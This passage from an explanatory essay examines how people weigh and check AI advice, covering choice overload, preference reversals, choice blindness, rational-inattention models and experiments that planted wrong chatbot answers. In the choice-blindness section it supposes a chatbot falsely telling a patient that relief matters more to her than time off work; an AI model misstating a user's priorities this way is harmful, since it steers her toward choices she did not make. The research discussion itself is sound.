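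Different shortcuts can also lead the same patient to different treatments. If she looks at relief alone, she chooses surgery. If she requires at least a 55% chance of relief, at most two weeks off work and at most a 50% chance of more treatment, she chooses exercise, because the first requirement rules out tablets, the second rules out surgery and the third rules out injections. The chatbot's case for surgery also begins with relief. A patient who checks the recommendation by looking at relief will therefore agree with it and may feel she has confirmed it, although she has only repeated the chatbot's choice of what matters most.

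### Choice overload

A longer list adds more steps and may also make people less willing to choose at all. In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that 30% of shoppers who stopped at a grocery store display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% at a display of 24. Psychologists call such effects choice overload, a term that covers lower satisfaction and more regret as well as putting off the decision.

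The jam result did not hold up as a general rule. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of adding options was close to zero, but results varied widely, and in some experiments people were better off with more options. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) later found a significant overall effect in an analysis that accounted for how hard the options were to compare, how difficult the task was, how unsure people were of what they wanted, and what they were trying to achieve.

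The two analyses differ mainly because Scheibehenne's averages across situations and the later one separates them. If extra options help people who know what they want and hinder people who don't, experiments with equal numbers of both would show an average effect near zero, while an analysis that separated the two groups would find overload in the second. Scheibehenne's average depends on the mixture of situations that researchers happened to test, so it can't rule out overload in a particular situation. The later analysis relies on sorting experiments that others had already run, so a new experiment that varied the same factors would be a stronger test.

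The patient resembles the people Chernev's group would expect to suffer from overload, because her options are hard to compare and she may not know what a week of work is worth to her. She is free to disregard some options, and Zhang and Xu, who tried to reconcile the conflicting findings mathematically, treat this freedom as part of the puzzle. But she has to know something about a treatment to disregard it sensibly. If the chatbot shortens the list, it may spare her the overload, but she cannot tell from the shorter list what it left out. The usual measures of overload would not detect this loss, because a patient can be satisfied and confident and decide at once after examining very little.

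### Trade-offs that people avoid

Weighing options takes effort, and some trade-offs, such as money against safety, are also painful to think about. In experiments published in 1998, Mary Frances Luce had people choose between cars whose good points conflicted. When the conflict was more distressing, participants more often kept an option they already had or put off the decision. Those who avoided the trade-off in this way reported less negative emotion afterward.

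People may think as much or more when a choice distresses them. In 1997, Luce, Bettman and Payne studied people choosing which of several needy children a charity should support. They used Mouselab, a program that hides each piece of information in a box until the participant opens it. In the more upsetting versions of the task, participants opened more boxes and took longer, but they more often compared children on one attribute than looked through several attributes of one child. Someone who compares the children's health, then their living conditions, can collect a great deal of information without deciding how much of one is worth how much of the other.

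The patient could do the same with the knee table. She might study complication rates for twenty minutes and never ask herself what risk she would accept to avoid eight weeks without income. She could also avoid that question by adopting a chatbot's verdict, though this is an inference, because Luce's participants had no adviser. If it is right, it complicates the idea that higher stakes make unwilling people check more. Higher stakes raise the value of checking the facts, but they can also make the trade-off more painful, and the patient may respond by analyzing the facts more and thinking less about the trade-off.

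### Preferences constructed during the choice

Reflection is easier to describe if people already have priorities and need only consult them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like these:

- an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4
- a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40

The average winnings are $3.56 for the safer bet and $4.44 for the other. Many people choose the safer bet, but many of them put a higher price on the other when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In one of the original experiments, nearly three-quarters of the 173 participants did this every time they chose the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that a question about price draws attention to the dollars, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning.

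Slovic (1975) found a related pattern in choices that did not involve chance. He described two options that differed on two attributes, left out one number and asked participants to fill in a value that would make the options equally good. When they later had to choose between these options, most picked the one that was better on the more important attribute. They had therefore given that attribute more weight when they chose than when they filled in the missing number.

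Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences while they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. The patient's choice could therefore depend on whether the chatbot asks which treatment she prefers or how many weeks off work she would accept for another 20 percentage points of relief. Given Slovic's result, the first question would push her toward relief if she cares about that most, while the second might lead her to choose exercise. Neither answer is a mistake, and she has no truer answer to check them against.

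Economists were skeptical, and in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the reversals came from weak incentives or poor experimental method. They found that the reversals persisted with real money. Later experiments reduced them by letting traders repeatedly exploit the inconsistency, so that participants lost money and soon became consistent. So people can learn stable preferences, at least between simple bets, if they get quick and repeated feedback. The patient won't get repeated feedback, because she will choose a knee treatment only once or twice in her life.

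People still have some preferences. Nobody in these experiments would have chosen $4 over $40 at the same odds, and the patient surely prefers a lower complication rate to a higher one. But she may have no fixed sense of how much income a lower complication rate is worth to her.

### Choice blindness

People may also fail to notice when they are given an option they didn't choose. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap at once on 13% of these trials, and on at most 26% when every later report of suspicion is included. On the other trials, they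 explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned features that only this face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

The stakes of those choices were low, and the two faces were fairly similar. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) therefore tried the method on moral opinions. People rated their agreement with statements on a form, and a hidden strip of paper reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of their original answer.

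Politeness may explain some of this, since contradicting an experimenter is awkward, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. In the experiment with faces, most participants who had noticed nothing were sure, when asked, that they would notice such a switch.

In a long conversation, a chatbot may write "since relief matters more to you than time off work" when the patient never said this, or said the opposite an hour earlier. The experiments suggest that she could accept the claim and even defend it. A longer appointment or higher stakes would not obviously help her notice the error. Unlike the participants, she could reread what she wrote, but she would need a reason to do so.

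### Decision aids and saved effort

In a series of experiments in the early 1990s, Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat tested whether people would analyze more if a computer did the tedious work, as designers of early decision software had hoped. Participants chose between options such as apartments, and some had a program that could sort the options, hide them or do the calculations. Todd and Benbasat recorded them thinking aloud as they chose. People who had the program did not use more information than people who didn't. They seemed to use the program to reduce their effort, and they changed their way of choosing to suit whatever it made easy.

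The number of operations helps explain this. A program that multiplies and adds removes 44 of the patient's 95 steps, but the remaining 51 are far more than the shortcut's 18, so if she wants to save effort, she will still take the shortcut. Todd and Benbasat's later work fits this explanation, because people did switch to full weighting when the program made it about as easy as the alternative.

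A chatbot can go further than an aid that only adds up the patient's numbers, making full weighting easier than any shortcut. The analysis may be more thorough than one she would have done alone. But the simpler aid still requires her to say what matters to her. If a chatbot will proceed without that information, the easiest course is for her to skip thinking about what matters as well as doing the arithmetic.

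### AI support for uncertain choices

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether conversational AI has the same effect as the older programs, and their results differ. For *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) built an assistant that summarized the notes participants took while searching for information and, after each summary, asked what they cared about or still needed to know. Participants uncovered facts one at a time about two options and decided when to stop. In the main study, 54 people worked on invented scenarios with 25 facts per option. They lost 3 points for each fact they uncovered and earned 50 for choosing the better option.

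With the assistant, people chose the better option more often, especially when important and unimportant facts came in random order. They also uncovered more facts and switched between the options more, the opposite of what Todd and Benbasat would predict. This may be because the assistant worked only from the participants' own notes and gave no recommendation for them to adopt. A researcher also watched each session through screen sharing, which probably had an effect too.

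More searching was not always worthwhile. Fewer than half of the participants who had the assistant stopped within the range that Quan and Chin had calculated to be best. The form of the summary affected confidence more than accuracy. Participants were more confident with short summaries of the essential meaning than with detailed ones, but they were no more accurate on average across the three orders of facts. The short summaries did improve accuracy when the order was random. A patient who feels more confident after reading a short summary therefore can't assume that she understands the options better.

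Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts that gave access to the same records. Their 134 participants, all managers in manufacturing and related industries, used one or the other to solve three problems about machine data.

| Problem | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% |
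| Middle | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% |

Managers found the work less demanding with the chatbot than with the dashboard on all three problems, though the difference was smaller on the two harder ones. On the hardest, chatbot users felt less burdened but were no more accurate, and both groups averaged only about half the maximum score. This is closer to Todd and Benbasat's finding that people use an aid to save effort. The researchers suggest that a chart stays in view and lets people compare several figures at once, while in a conversation they have to remember earlier answers or go back for them. Everyone solved the problems in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the changes across problems. The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's.

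These two experiments are thin evidence about AI advice on conflicting goals. They involved fewer than 200 people in their main samples, and both used problems with right answers. In the manufacturing problems, the data determined the answer. Quan and Chin made one option better by giving every fact an importance score and adding up the scores. A participant who had different priorities from the people who set the scores could have chosen well for herself and still been marked wrong. Quan and Chin's earlier study, also with 54 people, used more familiar decisions about apartments, investments and medicines, but scored them in the same way.

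A closer test would ask people for their priorities first, let an AI rank or describe the options in different ways, and see whether their choices still matched those priorities. If a participant's choice departed from her stated priorities, the AI might have led her away from what she wanted, or, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's work suggests, the first question might have produced priorities she never really held. Researchers could ask for the priorities in several ways and use only the consistent ones as a standard, but this would leave out the trade-offs that people find hardest.

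## Formal models of when checking is worth its cost

A patient who accepts a chatbot's advice after twenty seconds may be careless, or she may have better uses for her time. Whether she was careless depends on how much checking would have been worthwhile, which economists and psychologists have built models to work out.

### A rule for a single check

Under the simplest rule, a person should check when

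p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking catches an error if there is one, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that checking prevents.

Suppose bad advice about her knee would cost the patient $10,000, and she would catch half of all errors by tracing the table's 24 entries to their sources. This takes two hours, which costs her $100 if she values her time at $50 an hour. The check is worth its cost only if more than 2% of such advice is wrong, because at 2% it would save her an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100.

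| Share of advice that is wrong | Expected cost if she doesn't check | Expected cost if she checks | Errors she acts on in 10,000 decisions, if she takes the cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $350 | 250 |
| 2.1% | $210 | $205 | 105 |
| 1.9% | $190 | $195 | 190 |
| 1% | $100 | $150 | 100 |

If the AI improves from 5% errors to 1%, she should stop checking. Her expected cost falls from $350 to $100, although every remaining error now gets past her. A small improvement that crosses the 2% mark, such as from 2.1% to 1.9%, also leads her to stop checking, and she then acts on almost twice as many errors as before. She is still $15 better off on average because she saves the $100 cost of checking, so counting only the errors would wrongly suggest that the better AI had made things worse.

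The rule applies to one check at a time, so it can't show that advice deserves no check. At a 1% error rate, the patient shouldn't spend two hours tracing entries. But a ten-minute call to her doctor uses about $8 worth of her time, and if it catches even 30% of errors, it prevents a loss of $30 on average.

The rule also assumes that checking never leads her to reject good advice. If the two-hour check made her reject 2% of good advice, at a cost of $2,000 each time, it would be worthwhile only if the AI's error rate were above about 2.8%. d may also fall as the AI improves, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. That would make checking a good AI even less worthwhile.

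### Rational inattention

In practice, people can also check partially. The patient can glance at the table, look harder at whatever seems odd and stop when she feels sure enough. Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims developed in the early 2000s, covers such cases. It assumes that people choose how much information to process, and which, because processing it takes effort.

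The theory usually measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. If a person is confident to degree μ that the advice is right, her uncertainty is the entropy

H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ)

which is greatest at μ = 0.5 and zero when she is certain either way. Looking costs her λ times the average fall in entropy, so λ is the price of attention. Tiredness, time pressure or a harder problem would all raise it.

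Take a choice between accepting and rejecting a recommendation, where a correct choice is worth 1 and a mistake 0. In 2015, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out how a person who spends her attention in the best possible way would behave. If she accepts a share q of all recommendations, she accepts right ones with probability

q·e^(1/λ) / (q·e^(1/λ) + 1 − q)

and wrong ones with probability

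q / (q + (1 − q)·e^(1/λ))

When attention takes little effort, e^(1/λ) is large, so she accepts nearly all the right advice and little of the wrong advice. When attention takes a lot of effort, she is almost as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice.

The average of the two, weighted by how often the advice is right, has to equal q. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use this condition to solve for q:

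q = (μ·(e^(1/λ) + 1) − 1) / (e^(1/λ) − 1)

As her initial confidence μ rises, so does q, and it reaches 1 when

μ = e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

She accepts everything without checking once her confidence reaches 0.88 for λ = 0.5, or 0.98 for λ = 0.25. By symmetry, she rejects everything without checking once her confidence falls to 0.12 or 0.02, respectively.

Only the ratio of λ to the stakes matters, so doubling the value of a correct choice has the same effect as halving λ. Under Boyacı and colleagues' formulas, if λ is 0.5 and accepting wrong advice is twice as harmful as rejecting right advice, the threshold rises from 0.88 to 0.98. The patient should therefore want more confidence before an operation, which she can't undo, than before a course of exercise.

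The same formulas give the following results for equal stakes and λ = 0.5, assuming that she knows how often the AI is right.

| AI is right | Wrong advice accepted, per 100 recommendations | Right advice rejected, per 100 | Share of the wrong advice that she accepts | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5 | 4.4 | 19% | 0.154 |
| 80% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 53% | 0.068 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

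She ends up correct in 88% of cases whether the AI is right 60% or 80% of the time, because she keeps checking until she is 88% sure and then stops. The better AI starts her closer to that point, so its only benefit is that she does less checking.

She also makes a different mix of mistakes with the better AI, accepting more wrong advice and rejecting less of the right advice. An experimenter who measured only overreliance would conclude that she had become careless, although in the model she allocates her attention optimally in every row.

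### AI that rules out some cases

*Human and Machine* applies this theory to a person who receives an AI's input before deciding how carefully to investigate. The input is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and it takes no effort to absorb. In the basic version, a negative result from the AI means the answer is no, while a positive result only makes yes more likely.

In a hypothetical example, a rushed doctor has to decide which of 100 people with knee pain need an operation. Ten do, unnecessary and missed operations count equally, and λ is 0.5. Without AI, each person has a 10% chance of needing an operation, below the 12% at which examining them becomes worthwhile, so the doctor turns everyone down and is right 90% of the time. If an AI reads the scans and correctly rules out 80 people, half of the remaining 20 need an operation. The doctor then examines those 20 and makes about 2.4 mistakes.

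Accuracy rises from 90% to about 98%, but the number of people who have an unnecessary operation rises from zero to about 1.2, and the doctor's effort also rises from zero. The AI's information was all correct, but it removed the easy cases and left the ones where a closer look was worth the effort and could still lead to mistakes.

If λ is 0.25, perhaps because the clinic is quiet, the doctor would examine people even without the AI, and the AI roughly halves the attention this takes. In this example, the AI saves effort when λ is below about 0.37 and adds effort above it. *Human and Machine* describes the same general pattern, in which AI can make people work harder when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. A manager who brings in AI to relieve the busiest staff might therefore relieve the less busy ones instead.

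According to the theorem in the paper, AI input always improves the overall accuracy of decisions if the doctor knows exactly what a positive result is worth and the AI is never wrong when it rules someone out. Neither condition holds when a chatbot gives wrong advice in a confident tone, so the result doesn't apply to a patient who takes that confidence at face value.

### AI that explains its answers

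*Beyond the Black Box*, a later paper by the same researchers (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt), drops the assumption that the AI's information is accurate and adds explanations to the model. In the basic version, the AI is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and no better than a coin toss. The person doesn't know which, but an explanation gives her a hint that is correct with probability ξ. At ξ = 0.5 the hint is worthless, and at ξ = 1 it reveals for certain whether the AI is reliable.

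They illustrate this with a maze that has two possible exits, adapted from experiments by Vasconcelos et al. (2022) on overreliance. The AI names an exit, and its explanation highlights a path. If the path runs unbroken from start to exit, the person can see that the answer is right. A poor explanation might reveal that the AI picked the exit farthest from the start, a method that is correct half the time.

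Suppose that the AI is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, so it is right 75% of the time, and that λ is 0.5. The model gives these results:

| | No explanation | Fully revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Correct final answers, per 100 | 88 | 94 |
| Attention cost | 0.099 | 0.082 |

The explanation cuts overreliance by more than two-thirds but raises underreliance. When the person learns that the AI is only guessing, she relies on her own imperfect search and sometimes rejects a correct guess.

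In this example, a weaker explanation, one that is correct about the AI's reliability three times in four, saves the person some effort but doesn't improve accuracy. She makes exactly as many mistakes of each kind as before. Accuracy improves only above about 76%, when an explanation sometimes makes her confident enough to accept an answer without looking. An experiment that found no effect of explanations on accuracy could therefore have tested explanations that were useful but too weak. This may be partly why the experimental evidence, which *Beyond the Black Box* calls mixed, is hard to interpret.

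Explanations can also add work. If λ rises to 0.8, a person given no explanation is close to accepting whatever the AI answers, and her attention cost is only 0.026. A fully revealing explanation raises it to 0.065, because half the time she discovers that the AI is guessing and has to work through the maze herself. She makes better decisions as a result, but someone short of time will find the explanation a burden.

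All of this assumes that explanations take no effort to read. In an extension of the model, reading them does take effort, as it would if the AI wrote out "down, left, down, left" instead of highlighting the path. Boyacı and colleagues prove that if the explanation takes as much effort to process as the problem itself, the person does best to ignore it and decides as she would have without it. A 3,000-word rationale for a choice between four treatments may well take that much effort.

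### Resource rationality

Rational inattention assigns a cost to information, but much of the work of checking is thinking about information a person already has. In 2020, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a broader approach called resource rationality. On this view, a person should use the way of thinking with the highest expected payoff after subtracting the cost of the time and mental operations it takes. Its forerunners are Simon's work on bounded rationality and Payne's work on effort and accuracy.

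Good ways of thinking often stop early because each further step tends to add less than the one before. Suppose the patient asks several doctors, each independently right 70% of the time, and follows the majority verdict. One doctor gives her a 70% chance of being right, three give her about 78%, and five give her about 84%, so the second pair of extra opinions adds less than the first.

A weakness of both theories is that an observer can make almost any behavior look optimal by choosing the costs to fit. If someone accepts advice without checking it when she is only 80% confident in it, that is the best policy if her λ is at least 0.72. If she does the same at 60%, a λ of about 2.5 explains it. A single decision therefore can't refute the theory. A proper test would estimate a person's λ from some decisions and use it to predict her behavior when the stakes or the AI's accuracy change.

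A single λ also doesn't distinguish between the explanations for shallow checking. A high λ can represent a person who finds the advice tedious to check or one who finds it nearly impossible. In the model, either person will check if the stakes are high enough, but in reality no reward will let someone grasp a five-way interaction at a glance. No value of λ describes a person who hasn't noticed the need to check.

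### The case for deferring to the AI

The models show that accepting AI advice without checking it can be reasonable, though critics often treat it as a failure. Steyvers and Kumar point out that people could do well by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are. This holds even for someone who is quite good at spotting mistakes. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a patient doubts 60% of its wrong recommendations and only 10% of its right ones. In 1,000 recommendations, she would doubt 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. If she rejected every recommendation she doubted, she would reject 95 right ones and accept 20 wrong ones. That is 115 mistakes, even if she always found the right option after rejecting wrong advice. If she accepted everything, she would make 50.

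Her doubts still help her decide what to check. When she has one, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 5% to 24%, which makes the two-hour check clearly worthwhile. So the argument supports following the AI over an unverified hunch, but not ignoring the hunch.

Checking can also cost less when one organization does it for many people. If a regulator spent $1 million testing an AI's medical advice on behalf of a million patients, that would be $1 per patient, compared with $100 for each patient who checked alone. The regulator's experts would also catch errors that no patient could. People already rely on others' checks when they use bridges and medicines without repeating the engineers' calculations or the drug trials, and this isn't considered a surrender of their judgment.

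A person who fails to catch a planted error was not necessarily wrong to let it through. If the AI is usually right and a mistake costs her only a few cents, accepting all its advice may be her best option. Experiments that vary the effort and rewards of checking are more informative about whether she checked enough than experiments that only count missed errors.

This argument is convincing for routine factual advice from a system whose error rate independent testers have measured. It is less convincing for the patient, because she has to estimate p, d, L and c herself.

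### Misjudged error rates and costs

If the patient believes that 1% of the advice is wrong when the true figure is 5%, she skips the check and her expected cost rises by $150, from $350 to $500. The opposite mistake raises it by only $50. With these figures, she should lean toward checking if she is equally likely to err in either direction.

She can't easily learn the true rate from experience. If she never checks, she finds out about errors only when they cause visible harm, and the harm from a poor choice of treatment may never be traceable to the advice. Even if she does check, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2% she would need to check about 150 recommendations without finding an error, or about 300 if her checks catch only half of the errors. At $100 per check, 300 checks would cost about $30,000. No individual would do this, so her estimate of p has to come from other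 people's tests or from a general impression of the AI, which fluent text can make too favorable.

Published error rates are less useful than they seem because they are averages. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time overall might be wrong 0.2% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 8.2% of the time on the rest. A patient with an unusual condition who relies on the average will skip a check that she should make. She may most need to judge whether her question is an ordinary one, and she may not know enough medicine to do so.

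People can also misjudge c. The patient may assume that checking means two hours of reading medical journals and decide against it without considering the ten-minute call.

Sometimes the person who would do the checking doesn't bear the full loss from an error. An employee who uses AI to write a report for a client spends her own time on checking, while the client suffers most of the harm from a mistake. If she bears only a tenth of the $10,000 loss, the error rate above which checking is worth her time rises from 2% to 20%. It may then be rational for her to leave the report unchecked, even though the client would have good reason to object.

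### The cost of deciding how much to think

The rule leaves out the effort the patient needs to estimate its four quantities. She could first ask whether the estimates are worth making, but answering that also takes effort, and so on without end. Savage suspected this kind of paradox. Rational inattention models have the same problem. The person in the model finds, without effort, the best way to spread her attention over everything she might learn, which is a harder problem than choosing a knee treatment.

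Defenders of these models can reply that nobody has to do the calculation, because people may learn habits that approximate the right answer, such as checking anything expensive or irreversible. This is a good reply for decisions that people make often and with prompt feedback. For example, a programmer who accepts AI-written code every day will find out which kinds tend to fail. The patient has no such practice at choosing knee treatments, so her habits come from other decisions and may not suit this one.

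A crude rule can at least keep a person from deliberating endlessly about whether to check. If she spends a minute asking how much harm the worst plausible error would do and whether anyone could settle the matter quickly, she will avoid the worst misjudgments, though she won't have found the optimal amount of checking.

### Losses when values conflict

The rule also needs a figure for L, which is the hardest to supply when goals conflict. Suppose surgery would cost the patient $8,000 in lost income and give her a 20-percentage-point better chance of relief than exercise. Leaving aside the other rows of the table, the better choice depends on what relief is worth to her. If she values it at $20,000, the extra 20 points are worth $4,000, and she loses $4,000 by accepting the advice to have surgery. If she values it at $60,000, the extra points are worth $12,000, and she gains $4,000 by accepting.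 She can't work out what a mistake would cost until she knows how much relief matters to her, which is what she was supposed to learn by reflecting.

An economist might treat her priorities as one more unknown, which works if she has a settled value but hasn't worked it out yet. If the two values are equally likely, surgery and exercise look equally good at first. Half the time, reflection would reveal that surgery is a $4,000 mistake, so reflection is worth $2,000 on average, enough to justify many hours of thought. But the experiments on preference reversals suggest that she may not have a settled value. If thinking about relief leads her to $60,000 and thinking about income leads her to $20,000, reflection has not uncovered an error in the advice. There is then no true p for her to estimate, and d has no meaning either.

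She can still calculate the value of relief at which her choice would change, which is $40,000 here because 20% of that equals the lost income. A chatbot could do this arithmetic for her. If relief is clearly worth more or less to her than $40,000, she doesn't need an exact figure. If that isn't clear, she can't use any of these models to work out how much longer to think.

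## Experiments that give the public wrong AI advice

Whether a check is worth doing depends partly on how likely a person is to catch an error, and few people know how likely they are to catch one. Researchers can estimate this for groups by planting errors in some of an AI's answers and counting how often people accept them. That rate depends on both whether people check and how well they check.

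To count how many people were misled by wrong AI advice, an experiment needs a comparison group that answers without AI. Suppose 80 out of 100 people give the same wrong answer as the AI. If 60 of them would have given it without the advice, the AI misled only 20.

Experiments with planted errors also show what people decide but not how they reach the decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). All 18 studies in its overview table examine reliance, but only 6 examine verification and 2 examine skepticism. An experiment that records only final answers can't distinguish someone who accepts a wrong answer after thinking about it for a minute from someone who accepts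 it at once.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that planted errors in AI advice, with 1,372 participants in total. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The right answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

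A chatbot appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could use it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short explanation either way.

In Study 1, run in a university laboratory, 121 people worked without AI and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 had the chatbot, and they solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart but still followed most of the wrong ones.

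The 79.8% overstates the harm, because the planted answer was the one people tend to reach without help. The published figures imply that participants who left the chat closed solved about 45% of their puzzles, much like the group without AI, so those who opened it would probably have solved about as many on their own. So roughly 45 of every 100 wrong answers from the chatbot went to people who would otherwise have been right, but at most 20 of the 100 ended in a right answer. The chatbot therefore prevented at least 25 right answers, while about 55 of the 80 errors that people followed would have happened without it.

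The same problem affects how Shaw and Nave measure cognitive surrender. They count it whenever a participant consults the chatbot, receives a wrong answer and gives that answer. Across the three studies, participants did this on 73.2% of the trials on which they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They rejected the wrong answer and found the right one on 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong on 7.1%. The count includes someone who reaches the wrong answer "ten cents" alone and then sees the chatbot agree, although she has not surrendered any judgment. It also misses people who fit the definition because they copy a right answer without reading the rationale. The experiments are strong evidence that advice changes people's answers, but weaker evidence about how little they think before accepting it.

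The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It gave wrong answers because the experimenters told it what to answer, not because the model was old. Without such instructions, a current model would rarely fail these puzzles. It would instead make errors on harder questions, where people are probably less able to recognize them.

### A 30-second limit

Lack of time can't explain most of the acceptance of wrong advice in Study 2. Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they wanted. Participants with unlimited time followed 74.6% of the wrong advice, about as much as the 72.3% followed by those with 30 seconds.

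The time limit made the puzzles harder, lowering accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on one randomly placed puzzle without AI. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy when the advice was right was 80.0% without the limit and 71.3% with it. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 20.4% without the limit and 12.1% with it. Shaw and Nave conclude that accurate AI can cushion the effect of time pressure. People with right advice and a time limit did do much better than people with neither, but in the pooled data the limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both without AI and with right advice.

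The time limit seems to have mattered more after people had rejected the chatbot's answer. About three in four rejections of wrong advice led to the right answer without the limit, compared with fewer than one in three with it. Some of those failures may have been people running out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. Hurried participants appear to have doubted the chatbot nearly as often but to have been less able to find a better answer. A patient with an appointment in an hour could likewise suspect that the advice is wrong but not have time to work out what to do instead.

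### Pay with feedback

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to make 238 of their 450 online participants more careful. They paid this group 20 cents for each right answer, plus a ticket in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. The others received no bonus and no feedback.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |
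| Right advice followed after consulting the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI's advice was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI's advice was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The paid participants rejected twice as much wrong advice and also accepted slightly more of the right advice, so they had not simply become suspicious of the AI.

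But they also became much better at solving puzzles alone, which meant they had more correct answers that wrong advice could change. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the unpaid group and about 19 points in the paid group, so by this measure pay and feedback did not reduce the harm. The chatbot was wrong half of the time, and overall it did not help paid participants, who solved 63.3% of the puzzles with it and 64.2% without it.

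In the model of rational inattention, the odds of accepting right advice divided by the odds of accepting wrong advice equal e^(2/λ), where λ is the effort that attention takes relative to the stakes. The table implies a λ of about 3.5 for the unpaid group and 0.9 for the paid one. The first figure is very uncertain, because the unpaid group hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. Taken at face value, the effort fell almost fourfold relative to the value of a right answer, as one would expect if people had been unwilling to check. But the same figures could arise if feedback taught people that the chatbot makes mistakes and they were no more willing to make an effort than before. Since the same participants received both pay and feedback, Study 3 can't separate their effects.

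### Confidence, trust and ability

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers. In Study 1, average confidence rose about 12 points, from 65.3% without AI to 77.0% with it, while accuracy rose only about 5 points, to roughly 51%. Confidence was not reliably lower among participants who received more wrong advice.

In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, before any feedback. Their confidence averaged 77.5% on the puzzle without AI and 82.2% on the puzzles with AI, and it did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since 10 more points went with 22% higher odds of being right. But a patient who checks AI advice only when she feels unsure would get little warning that a particular piece of it is bad.

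Shaw and Nave also measured participants' trust in AI, their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and their need for cognition (how much they enjoy and seek out effortful thinking). They compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who corrected it. For each standard deviation increase in trust, the odds of following the wrong answer rose more than fourfold. The odds fell by about half for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition and by nearly two-thirds for each in fluid intelligence.

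These results match the explanations for shallow checking only loosely. Low intelligence could correspond to inability to check, low need for cognition to unwillingness, and high trust to a failure to notice that checking is needed. But in Study 2, only trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot. Participants also answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. And a person who solves such puzzles easily will recognize a wrong answer without being more inclined to check.

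No other team appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments. Two later projects, one with film trivia and one with science questions, test similar ideas.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether advice is right can still decline to act on it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how access to AI affects this. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Participants could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know.

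In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with stakes | AI, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded wrong advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
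| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: as 3, but advice appears automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

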